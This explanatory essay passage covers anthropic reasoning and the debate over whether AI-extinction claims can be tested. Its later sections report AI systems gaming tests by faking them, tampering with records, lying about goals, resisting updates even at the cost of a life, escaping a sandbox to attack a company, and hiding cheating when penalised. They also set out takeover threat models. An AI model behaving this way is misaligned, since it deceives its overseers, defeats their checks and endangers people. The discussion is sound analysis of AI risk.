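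*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the bias can be severe. The "shadow" is the set of past disasters that no living observer could discover. For example, we could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth in the last million years, because we would not exist if one had hit. So the absence of such a crater seems to give no reassurance.

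In their simplest model, P is the chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period and Q is the chance that humans survive one. Among histories in which humans survive the period, the proportion that include an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. Survivors who took the frequency in their own past as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in history-based estimates of the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone.

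Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence from our survival itself. Survivors of a dangerous past will usually find fewer disasters than one would expect. But survival is unlikely if the past was dangerous, so our survival is evidence that it wasn't.

This example compares the two effects. Suppose humans have lived through 22 periods and find traces of two eruptions, a frequency of 1 in 11. The table shows how likely this is if the true chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2, and if it is 1 in 11. In both cases, humans have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

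| Event | True chance is 1 in 2 | True chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive all 22 periods | 0.0002% | 15% |
| If they survive, they find exactly two eruptions | 28% | 1.9% |
| Humans survive and find exactly two eruptions | 0.00006% | 0.28% |

Given that we survived, finding two eruptions favours the higher risk by about 15 to 1. But survival itself favours the lower risk by about 79,000 to 1. Together they favour the lower risk by about 5,000 to 1, and the observed frequency of 1 in 11 is still the best estimate.

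Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's past. She would have existed even if everyone on Earth had died, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow, and she can reasonably take our long survival as a sign that the risk is low. Thomas argues that people on Earth should reach the same conclusion because they know the same facts about eruptions, even though only she could have discovered an eruption that killed everyone on Earth.

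The same reasoning removes the need for Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' correction. They assume that humans survived long enough to study their past, but that survival is part of the evidence that the risk was low. Including it as evidence in their calculation restores the original bounds.

A similar dispute concerns the safety of particle colliders. Some physicists have worried that a collider could trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that this was very unlikely, because cosmic rays have caused more violent collisions than a collider's on the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could observe a planet where the disaster had happened.

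Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They inferred with 95% confidence that the average wait for vacuum decay is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas calculates that using the age of the universe, with no correction, gives at least 4.5 billion years. Both results are reassuring, so the dispute matters less here.

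Thomas's argument is convincing for a single planet. It is more debatable in a universe with so many planets that some observers are bound to exist however high the risk is, since all of them would find that they had survived. Our survival would then be evidence of low risk only if we should expect to find ourselves in a universe with more observers, and philosophers disagree about that. But the extinction rates of other mammals, which don't depend on our survival, also suggest that the natural risk is low.

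### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie later published and developed it. The argument uses a person's birth rank, their position among all humans in order of birth. Newberry cites an estimate that about 100 billion people have been born so far, while others put our birth rank nearer to 60 billion. The difference doesn't affect the example below.

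Suppose there are only two possibilities. In a short history, 200 billion people will ever live. In a long one, 200 trillion will. After considering asteroids, wars, new technology and so on, you give the short history a 10% chance. The argument then runs as follows:

1. You should reason as if you were a random member of all the humans who will ever live. Bostrom calls this the self-sampling assumption.
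2. If history is short, your chance of having any particular birth rank up to 200 billion is 1 in 200 billion.
3. If history is long, your chance of having that same rank is 1 in 200 trillion.
4. Your actual rank is therefore 1,000 times more likely if history is short.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance of a short history:

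(0.1 × 1,000) / (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1) = 100/100.9 ≈ 99%

The calculation would be uncontroversial for numbered balls. If one urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000, and you draw number 7 from an urn chosen at random, you have almost certainly picked the urn with ten. The dispute is about whether a person's place in history is like a random draw.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that extinction is close. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, another 100 billion births would take nearly 800 years. The argument limits only the number of future people, so a much smaller population could last far longer.

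The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a simpler version without a prior probability. If your place in history is random, there is a 1 in x chance that you are among the first 1/x of all people, so there is only a 5% chance that the total number of humans will exceed 20 times the number born so far. Newberry points out that this version still gives an infinite average for the total, because the chance of a very large population shrinks too slowly as the population grows. Someone who cares about the expected number of future people could accept Gott's reasoning and still expect the future to be vast.

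Newberry also thinks the doomsday argument is at most a way to choose a starting probability when there is no other evidence. This is a good reply to Gott, whose method ignores everything we know about particular dangers. It is less effective against Carter and Leslie, because the 10% in the example already reflects that knowledge.

### Choosing a reference class

The self-sampling assumption needs a reference class, the set of observers from which you reason as if you were a random member. "All humans" is an ambiguous reference class because it could mean the species Homo sapiens or the whole genus Homo. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) observes that one person can carry out two overlapping doomsday calculations, one for each group.

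Suppose 100 billion members of Homo sapiens have been born, along with 25 billion earlier members of the genus. Gott's rule gives an even chance that the final total will be at most double the present one. That means an even chance of at most 100 billion more births if we count only Homo sapiens, or at most 125 billion if we count the whole genus. If no other species of Homo appears, both predictions are about the same future people.

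A narrower class can change the result much more. If a million people have ever heard of the doomsday argument, the same rule gives an even chance that no more than another million ever will. That could happen because everyone dies soon, or because people lose interest in the argument. Similarly, if the class contains only Homo sapiens, our species could have a short history because posthumans replace us and thrive.

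Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, considers the doomsday argument absurd because the choice of reference class is arbitrary. He thinks the choice reflects an ethical judgement, if anything, and that such a judgement should not affect how likely we think an asteroid impact is. *Doomsday rings twice* treats this as less of a problem, since everyone who reasons from frequencies has to decide which cases to group together. An insurer, for instance, can compare a driver with others of the same age or with others in the same town. But nobody can check which reference class better predicts extinction, as an insurer can check which grouping better predicts accidents.

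### Civilisations other than ours

So far the reference class has included only people from Earth. Knobe and colleagues argue that it must also include at least everyone whose experiences are indistinguishable from yours, because you can't tell which of them you are. If the universe contains infinitely many duplicates, these people live in civilisations with every possible lifespan.

Let f(S) be the frequency of short-lived civilisations and f(L) the frequency of long-lived ones, with N_S and N_L people in each. Before you take your birth rank into account, the chance that you are in a short-lived civilisation is

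P(S) = N_S f(S) / (N_S f(S) + N_L f(L))

This is lower than f(S), because long-lived civilisations contain more people. If 10% of civilisations are short-lived and the populations are the same as before, it is 0.1/(0.1 + 900), or about 1 in 9,000.

Your birth rank then favours a short history by 1,000 to 1, as in the original argument. The two adjustments cancel exactly:

P(S | your birth rank) = f(S) = 10%

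An example with ten civilisations, one short-lived and nine long-lived, shows the cancellation. Each has exactly one person with your birth rank. Of those ten people, one lives in the short-lived civilisation, so your chance of being that person is 10%, however many people are born later in the other nine.

This assumes that we know how common short-lived civilisations are. If we don't, our birth rank is evidence about how common they are. Most people in a universe full of long-lived civilisations would have later birth ranks than ours. Knobe and colleagues therefore infer that long-lived civilisations are probably rare everywhere, a conclusion they call "universal doomsday".

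They present the argument as a direct update of the frequency of short-lived civilisations. *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) objects that we should instead update our beliefs in different theories about that frequency, but agrees with their conclusion if the argument is put this way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all civilisations are short-lived and a 90% chance that all are long-lived. The calculation is then the same as in the original argument, and the chance that ours is short-lived rises to 99%.

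The result is milder if both theories allow for some civilisations of each kind. Imagine that you are equally unsure between two theories:

| Theory | Short-lived civilisations | Average population per civilisation | Probability before birth rank | Probability after birth rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival is common | 10% | 180 trillion | 50% | 10% |
| Survival is rare | 90% | 20 trillion | 50% | 90% |

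Each civilisation has one person with your birth rank, so such people make up a larger share of the population if the average civilisation is smaller. By about nine to one, this evidence favours the theory that survival is rare. The chance that our civilisation is short-lived rises from 50% to about 82%, whereas the original doomsday argument would raise it to 99.9%. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) likewise finds that the universal argument's conclusion is only mildly pessimistic for many reasonable starting beliefs, but very pessimistic for others.

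According to Knobe and colleagues, the universal argument gives us reason to worry that planetary systems like ours generally contain more dangerous asteroids than we thought, and to worry more about any technology that almost every civilisation would discover and few would survive. It doesn't make the orbit of one particular asteroid more worrying, because that orbit has no connection with what happens to other civilisations.

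However, the argument doesn't show what destroys civilisations. Olum had already calculated in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* that large, galaxy-settling civilisations would have to be rarer than about one in a billion for most individuals to live in small ones like ours. Nuclear war and natural disasters might end many civilisations, but he finds it hard to imagine that all but one in a billion would end this way or decide not to expand.

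### The self-indication assumption

Another way to resist both forms of the doomsday argument is to treat your own existence as evidence. According to the self-indication assumption, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal, because your existence is more likely if those hypotheses are true.

In the example with a single civilisation, the long history contains 1,000 times as many people as the short one, so your existence favours the long history by 1,000 to 1. Your birth rank favours the short history by the same amount, so the chance of a short history returns to 10%. The assumption also cancels universal doomsday, because it favours by nine to one the theory that survival is common, which returns that theory's probability to the original 50%.

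Knobe and colleagues reach 10% for our own civilisation without the self-indication assumption, because they count only people who actually exist somewhere. Under that assumption, we also compare people who would exist if different theories were true, so it affects what we should believe about the universe as a whole.

Neal shows that combining the self-indication assumption with the self-sampling assumption also solves the problem of the reference class. The size of the class cancels out, as long as it includes everyone who could have observed what you have. The probability of each hypothesis then depends only on how plausible it was to begin with and on how many people would have exactly your evidence if it were true. The short and long histories each contain one person with your birth rank and memories, so your evidence doesn't change their relative probability.

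The usual objection is Bostrom's story of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have two equally plausible theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a cheap experiment to test which is right, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. It seems absurd to settle a question in physics this way.

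The philosopher Bradley Monton replied that the philosopher in the story has forgotten to count her own location as evidence. A random observer is a trillion times less likely to be in that exact place if there are a trillion times as many observers. This would cancel her preference for the larger universe. But as *Doomsday rings twice* points out, that preference could then no longer cancel the doomsday argument, as it was supposed to.

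The paper's solution is that the same evidence can't count twice. If someone knows that their place in history would be filled even if history were short, they already know that they were born before all the extra people in a long history. Learning their exact birth rank therefore gives them no further evidence.

Neal thinks it is reasonable to favour one theory over another if it predicts more observers in each region of space. If it only predicts a larger universe, he doubts that the thought experiment supports any clear conclusion. His preferred method uses neither assumption. Instead, you ask how likely it is that someone with exactly your memories exists. This usually gives the same answers as using the two assumptions together. He applies it mainly to universes too small to contain anyone else with your memories, because in an infinite universe such a person would exist whether humanity's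 history was short or long.

*Doomsday rings twice* also presents a new doomsday argument, based on importance instead of birth rank. Many writers believe we live at an unusually dangerous time, after which humanity will be either extinct or much safer. If so, people alive now would have far more influence over the future than anyone born later. Suppose 10 billion people live through this period. They would be 10% of everyone in a history of 100 billion people, but only 0.01% in a history of 100 trillion. If you give the short history a 5% chance and then learn that you are one of the influential people, the chance of the short history rises to 98%.

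According to the paper, the self-indication assumption can't cancel this result because our location has already cancelled it, but this seems wrong under Neal's formula. Whether history is short or long, only one person has both your location and your importance. The two facts together therefore favour a short history by 1,000 to 1, not by a million to 1, which the self-indication assumption fully cancels. The paper also mentions that we could avoid the result by concluding that we have much less influence over the distant future than we thought.

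### Observers beyond the horizon

Knobe and colleagues bring the chance that our civilisation is short-lived back down from 99% to 10% by counting observers who are almost certainly too far away for us ever to contact. If we counted only observers in the reachable universe, and ours were the only civilisation there, the original doomsday argument would apply again.

Ćirković sees no particular difficulty in counting distant observers whose light hasn't reached us yet but with whom we may have contact in the future. He considers it unclear whether observers permanently beyond our event horizon belong in the total.

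He also thinks that leaving out the second group creates a problem for the self-indication assumption. An event horizon limits the number of observers who count, so the assumption would favour a universe without one. When he wrote, astronomers had recently found evidence that our universe has an event horizon, but that evidence is weaker if dark energy is fading.

In an infinite universe, the total number of observers is infinite under every theory, so comparing totals can't help us choose between them. Ćirković suggests comparing the number of observers in a given volume of space instead. This makes some of the assumption's predictions look implausible, because energy and living space limit how many observers a region can support. It also means a theory doesn't become more likely merely because it implies a larger universe. Knobe and colleagues also avoid infinite totals, by counting within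 a growing sphere.

They have a good reason to include distant duplicates. If somebody far away has exactly your experiences, those experiences don't show which of you is on this planet. But that doesn't make the duplicate a member of humanity. Someone can hold that humanity will be extinct when the last of Earth's descendants dies, and still count people in other galaxies when working out how likely extinction is.

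## The dispute over whether claims of extinction by AI can be tested

Humanity's long survival is a poor guide to the danger from a superintelligence, because nobody has yet built one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) nevertheless make a confident prediction in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some critics object that nobody could expect to survive a test that confirmed this prediction.

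### What the book's title means

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the full version of the claim. If any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The claim has these parts:

- The condition is that somebody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. The authors mean a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task.
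- The membership rule covers people only. A superintelligence that outlived us would be part of humanity under Bostrom's definition, but its survival wouldn't make "everyone dies" false.
- The region is the Earth. If a colony on Mars survived, the claim could be true without humanity being extinct.
- The claim allows no survivors.
- There is no deadline, either for building the machine or for the deaths that follow.

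"Everyone will die" is literally true of any group of people, but the book's subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, specifies the cause.

The book's title also sounds more certain than Yudkowsky and Soares are. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A doctor might save the friend, but nobody would add that to the warning. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it overwhelmingly more likely that everyone dies than that anyone survives. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

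### What would refute it

If somebody builds a superintelligence by current methods and even one person is still living on the Earth long afterwards, the claim that everyone would die is false. Like other conditional claims, it needs a deadline and precise terms so that a defender can't explain survivors away. A stricter version would be: "If a company trains a neural network that outperforms every human at almost every mental task, nobody will be alive on the Earth ten years later."

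Survivors would not strictly contradict a claim that death is overwhelmingly likely, but they would be strong evidence against it. Imagine someone who is evenly split between a theory that gives a 99% chance of everyone dying and a theory that gives a 10% chance. If people survive, the probability of the first theory falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 1.1%

The book's claim is therefore falsifiable in Popper's sense. The critics' real complaint is that the decisive test might kill everyone, and that the theory makes no predictions that could be tested more safely beforehand.

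### Whether an AI in power would spare anyone

A superintelligence might take control of the world and leave some people alive, since keeping them alive could take very little of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky considers a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with machinery to capture its light. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of that light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could afford but would refuse to give.

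The comparison shows that a low price alone isn't a reason to pay. But rich people give money to causes they care about, so the argument doesn't show that an AI with a slight concern for people would let them die. An AI might also have a practical reason to kill people. One argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* is that people left alive could build a rival AI.

In a separate discussion, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up a small preference for human freedom from its training data. Even if it did, they argue, its other preferences would distort this one, much as people who want to preserve nature might still remove its worst parasites. The AI might edit humans to its liking. It might grant every wish within a small energy budget, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Or it might digitise everyone's brain and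 leave the copies in a simulation, where the first to master the system would rule the others until the stars died.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these examples as illustrations, not predictions, since they don't expect an AI to care about us even this much. The examples are a good argument that slight concern might not give us a future worth having, but a much weaker one that nobody would be left, since people or their digital copies survive in several of them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful about the survivors' lives, arguing that a superintelligence that decided to keep humanity would have no reason to do so badly, within whatever resources it set aside.

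Other people who worry about AI expect many deaths but think total extinction is less likely. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people nearer to 50% than to 99%. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has put the chance of literal extinction below 50%, but the chance of extinction or something comparably bad above 50%. He thinks an AI that took over would probably leave humanity a tiny share of the universe, partly because it might care about us a little.

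These are judgements about a kind of mind nobody has observed, so they are mainly useful for showing how much the definition matters. The table applies the book's claim to several outcomes after somebody builds a superintelligence.

| Outcome | Is "everyone dies" true? | Has AI taken over? | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless what replaces us is valuable enough |
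| A few thousand people live in an enclosure run by AI | No | Yes | Almost certainly |
| AI keeps only people it has edited | Depends on whether they still count as human | Yes | Very probably |
| AI digitises every brain and destroys the bodies | Yes, if only Homo sapiens counts | Yes | Depends on the lives of the copies |
| AI permanently rules eight billion people and treats them well | No | Yes | Depends on how much of the future's value is lost |
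| AI does what people ask | No | No | Not unless people use it to cause one |

### Christiano's warning about a takeover

In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the main method of training chatbots from human feedback, made a prediction with a time limit, saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the text, and Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) gives the date of the lecture. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

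He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that nobody could stop them any more than one person could stop the US military. He thinks many people could well die during a takeover or soon after. But he says a takeover would end human self-determination "even if we don't die", so his warning isn't a prediction of extinction.

Christiano has no quantitative model of the risk and calls any number subjective opinion. If companies built AI as fast as they could, he compares the chance of a takeover to a coin flip, though he hopes the real figure is much lower. According to Infobae, in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

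A 15% chance of takeover implies a 1.5% chance of extinction from takeover if one takeover in ten would kill everyone, and a 13.5% chance if nine in ten would. Someone who moves from one of these views to the other should change their forecast, but Redwood Research argues that they usually shouldn't change what they do about takeover, because the outcome would be terrible either way.

A prediction of takeover is easier to check than a prediction of extinction because people may survive to check it. By November 2029, we should know whether AI systems openly run the world, though a secret takeover would be harder to detect. But the absence of a takeover wouldn't refute a claim of "high risk" or an estimate of 15%, just as survival wouldn't refute a 10% chance of extinction.

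### The charge that the theory makes no early predictions

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the best-known version of the objection that claims of extinction by AI can't be tested. They founded the AI company Mechanize and report that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world through their work there. They argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should make predictions about existing AI systems, and they call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence.

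The theory draws on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans invented birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies can likewise reward an AI for being helpful and end up with one that has a different goal, which will become obvious only once the AI has the power to achieve it.

Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change a brain only through the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life. Training an AI adjusts every connection in its network directly, so they expect a much closer match between what developers reward and what they get. They compare training to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, who will probably condemn it too. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of their essay answers that although developers can adjust every connection, they don't know what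 each one should be, and they make all the adjustments through a simple scoring rule that could easily fit in a genome.

The two sides also disagree about whether developers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test methods only on an AI too weak to kill everyone, and that those methods must then work the first time on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp break between the two. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't conquer the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar stage. Kraus also thinks the break is far from certain. The theories do make different predictions here. If there were a long period in which AI could resist control but not defeat humanity, engineers would get the practice that Yudkowsky and Soares think they will lack.

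### Six pieces of evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares do appeal to existing systems. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page on the book's website, they list six cases that they think show "alien drives":

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models were willing to let a person die, or acted as if they were, to avoid an update.
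- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks by faking tests.
- Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, and some of these users became psychotic or suicidal.

Barnett and colleagues say that every item fits a theory of "human drives" better, pointing out that Hitler was human. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AI every day without finding it plotting to kill everyone.

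Their explanation fits several of the cases, since an employee who feared dismissal might lie and a student might fake a result. It fits others less well. S.K., in a line-by-line reply to the essay, notes that Grok had only been instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Few people would respond to that instruction by calling themselves Hitler. S.K. also mentions a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals and got users to post about them. According to the book's website, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled up Minecraft players in a small box to protect them.

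But an AI doesn't need alien drives to be dangerous. Another commenter on the essay observes that a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also cause a disaster. If the six cases show human drives, they show some of the worst ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that small flaws could be disastrous in an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, whether its motives are human or alien. It argues that developers should instead aim for AI that follows instructions safely, which leaves more room for error.

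The two sides also disagree about what a chatbot's good behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares give it little weight, because companies train chatbots repeatedly until they sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss anybody's kindness this way. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. This is a fair objection to assuming hidden malice, but chatbots, unlike the colleague, have been trained to look harmless.

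It is consistent to treat bad behaviour as stronger evidence than good behaviour. Suppose an AI with hidden drives would misbehave in 5% of unfamiliar situations and a safe one in 1%. A single case of misbehaviour would favour hidden drives by 5 to 1, while one of good behaviour would favour safety by only 1.04 to 1. But a hundred independent cases with no misbehaviour would favour safety by about 60 to 1.

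Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the cases aren't independent, because the same training produces all of them. S.K. adds that no current AI could survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by attacking us now. If that is right, peaceful behaviour from weak systems can't distinguish the two theories, and so can't support the book's theory. Evidence for the book's theory would have to come from behaviour that the two sides predict differently.

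A correct prediction deserves less credit if other theories made it too. A commenter on the essay points out that researchers knew about AI systems exploiting their scoring rules before MIRI existed. In a 1998 study, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. A chatbot faking a test confirms that this problem is real, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

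### Is falsifiability symmetric?

Barnett had made a similar complaint in an earlier online discussion. Kokotajlo replied that no theory is unfalsifiable on its own, because we can test a theory only against another one that predicts different observations. If the pessimists and the optimists expect the same things until a superintelligence arrives, neither side can use the lack of a test against the other.

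Another commenter disagreed, using the claims "Jesus will come again" and "Jesus will not come again" as an example. If Jesus came tomorrow, that would refute the second claim, but his not having come by any particular date would not refute the first, even though the two claims are exact opposites.

Kokotajlo answered that a day without Jesus is still slight evidence against his return. How strong the evidence becomes as the days add up depends on when a theory predicts the return. If a theory implied a 1% chance of it each year, the chance of a century without it would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. Under a rival theory that ruled out his return, that chance would be 100%, so the century would favour the rival by about 2.7 to 1. The same century would be almost no evidence against a theory that allowed his return at any time in an unlimited future.

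The commenter is right about strict refutation, and Popper's distinction between existential and universal statements applies to both "an AI will kill everyone some day" and "no AI will ever kill everyone". Kokotajlo is right about evidence, because an observation that is three times as likely on one theory as on another supports the first over the second exactly as much as it counts against the second.

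Adding a condition and a deadline to each claim removes most of the disagreement. One claim becomes "if somebody builds a superintelligence, everyone will be dead ten years later", and the other becomes "if somebody builds a superintelligence, somebody will be alive ten years later". Building a superintelligence and waiting ten years would refute one of them. The optimists' claim about superintelligence is therefore as untested as the book's. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* largely agrees with Barnett and colleagues that the pessimists' theory is hard to refute, but says that sceptics have a similar problem. It still favours the sceptics somewhat, because people made earlier technologies safe by testing and improving them.

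Kokotajlo also argued that the pessimists had made predictions, such as that AI would become powerful and act as a unified agent. He compared them to someone who says that a fire will spread through a room and kill a dog. If the fire spreads, that counts against anyone who expected it to go out, but not against someone who expected it to spread and thinks the dog will escape. Barnett's side belongs in the second group, since it also expects powerful AI.

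Commenters disagreed about whether a good theory has to predict the steps on the way to disaster. Some thought it doesn't, since anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat them without knowing its moves. Others replied that an astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact can also say where the asteroid will appear before it hits. The chess prediction is credible because chess programs have already beaten people many times. There is no comparable record of contests with a superintelligence, so a very confident forecast of disaster needs other support.

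If supporters of the theory have become more confident because of what AI systems have done, they should be able to describe behaviour that should have made them less confident. If they can't, then by their own theory the evidence shouldn't have made them more confident.

### A list of routes that never ends

A different objection, from one reader of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, is that no amount of evidence would be enough to refute its argument. Bostrom describes many routes to a superintelligence and many ways it could go wrong, so if critics rule out one route, others remain.

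Kokotajlo and others replied that a theory doesn't become unfalsifiable because it lists several possibilities. An aeroplane can crash in many ways, and engineers can still investigate each one. Suppose there are five independent routes to extinction, each with a 10% chance. The total risk is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Ruling out one route lowers the risk to 34%, and ruling out all five lowers it to zero. The objection succeeds only if supporters add a new route whenever one is ruled out, without lowering the total risk. This can happen with AI, because a superintelligence might find methods that nobody has thought of. RAND's study of three methods of extinction drew this reply.

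The book's argument depends on several steps all being true, and Kraus asks about three of them: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what people would do beforehand. If each had an independent 80% chance of going badly, the chance that all three did would be about 51%. Critics can therefore weaken the conclusion by attacking any one step, even if they can't list every way an AI might kill people.

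### Evidence that could change people's minds

Both sides have described evidence that should matter to them, but they seldom give a number or a date. Barnett and colleagues ask for specific evidence of hidden hostile motives, and they would have less confidence in gradual improvement if AI jumped from weakness to overwhelming power. Yudkowsky and Soares tell people to look at how AI behaves in strange, high-pressure situations. S.K. says rejecting the book's argument would require showing that superintelligence is impossible, that tests on weaker systems are enough, or that good goals carry over easily from one AI to the next.

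*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* suggests that people might settle the question of deception by learning to read an AI's internal workings. It calls this a very high bar, and a pessimist could still say that later systems will be different. In the online discussion with Barnett, one supporter of MIRI's view predicted that researchers would continue to lack a clear theory of how to align AI, so finding one would be evidence against that view.

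| Observation | Which view it would favour | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI secretly works against people outside an invented scenario | The book's | In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked a real company |
| Developers fix bad behaviour in each new model, and it stays fixed | Barnett and colleagues' | Chatbots have become easier to control, but some models learn to cheat more cleverly |
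| People can read an AI's goals from its internal workings | Barnett and colleagues', if the goals are safe | Kraus described chatbots as still fundamentally opaque in 2025 |
| AI gains power through many visible stages | Barnett and colleagues' | AI has improved very quickly, but people have seen stages in between |

The July 2026 incident is the most important new evidence. OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026), the agents got out and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Infobae reports that the agents were cheating to get a good mark on a computer security test and tampered with records.

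According to Christiano, the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. In Christiano and Wiblin's summary, the main differences were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. Those differences matter more to the question of whether AI will want to kill us than to the question of whether many AI systems will cooperate against their developers' wishes. Barnett and colleagues wrote eight months earlier that people rarely, if ever, caught AI plotting to kill everyone. The incident doesn't contradict that, but it makes the general absence of such plots less reassuring.

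Barnett and colleagues could also claim some support from the incident. The agents were capable enough to do damage but not to win, which is the intermediate stage they predicted, and OpenAI says it changed its testing afterwards. Whether those changes work on stronger models will be a better test than the incident itself. If they do, that would support the case for gradual improvement, but if the models only get better at hiding their behaviour, as Christiano says they sometimes do when developers penalise cheating, that would support the book's argument.

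The speed of progress is also ambiguous. According to Infobae, Christiano cites a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, on which AI's success rate rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year. The rise was gradual enough for people to watch, but a stage that lasts a few months gives engineers much less time to learn than the decades they had with cars and aeroplanes.

Two commenters on the essay discussed settling their disagreement with a bet. An ordinary bet on extinction is useless to the person who expects it, because they could never collect their winnings. Under the terms the commenters considered, the doubter would pay the worrier $1,000 at once, and the worrier would pay back $2,000, adjusted for growth in global stocks, at the end of 2034 if the world was still much the same. Someone who thought the worrier might not pay would want better terms. The worrier also expected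 that AI might bring limitless wealth instead of death, which would make the debt just as easy to ignore, so taking the bet would show a belief in drastic change more than in extinction.
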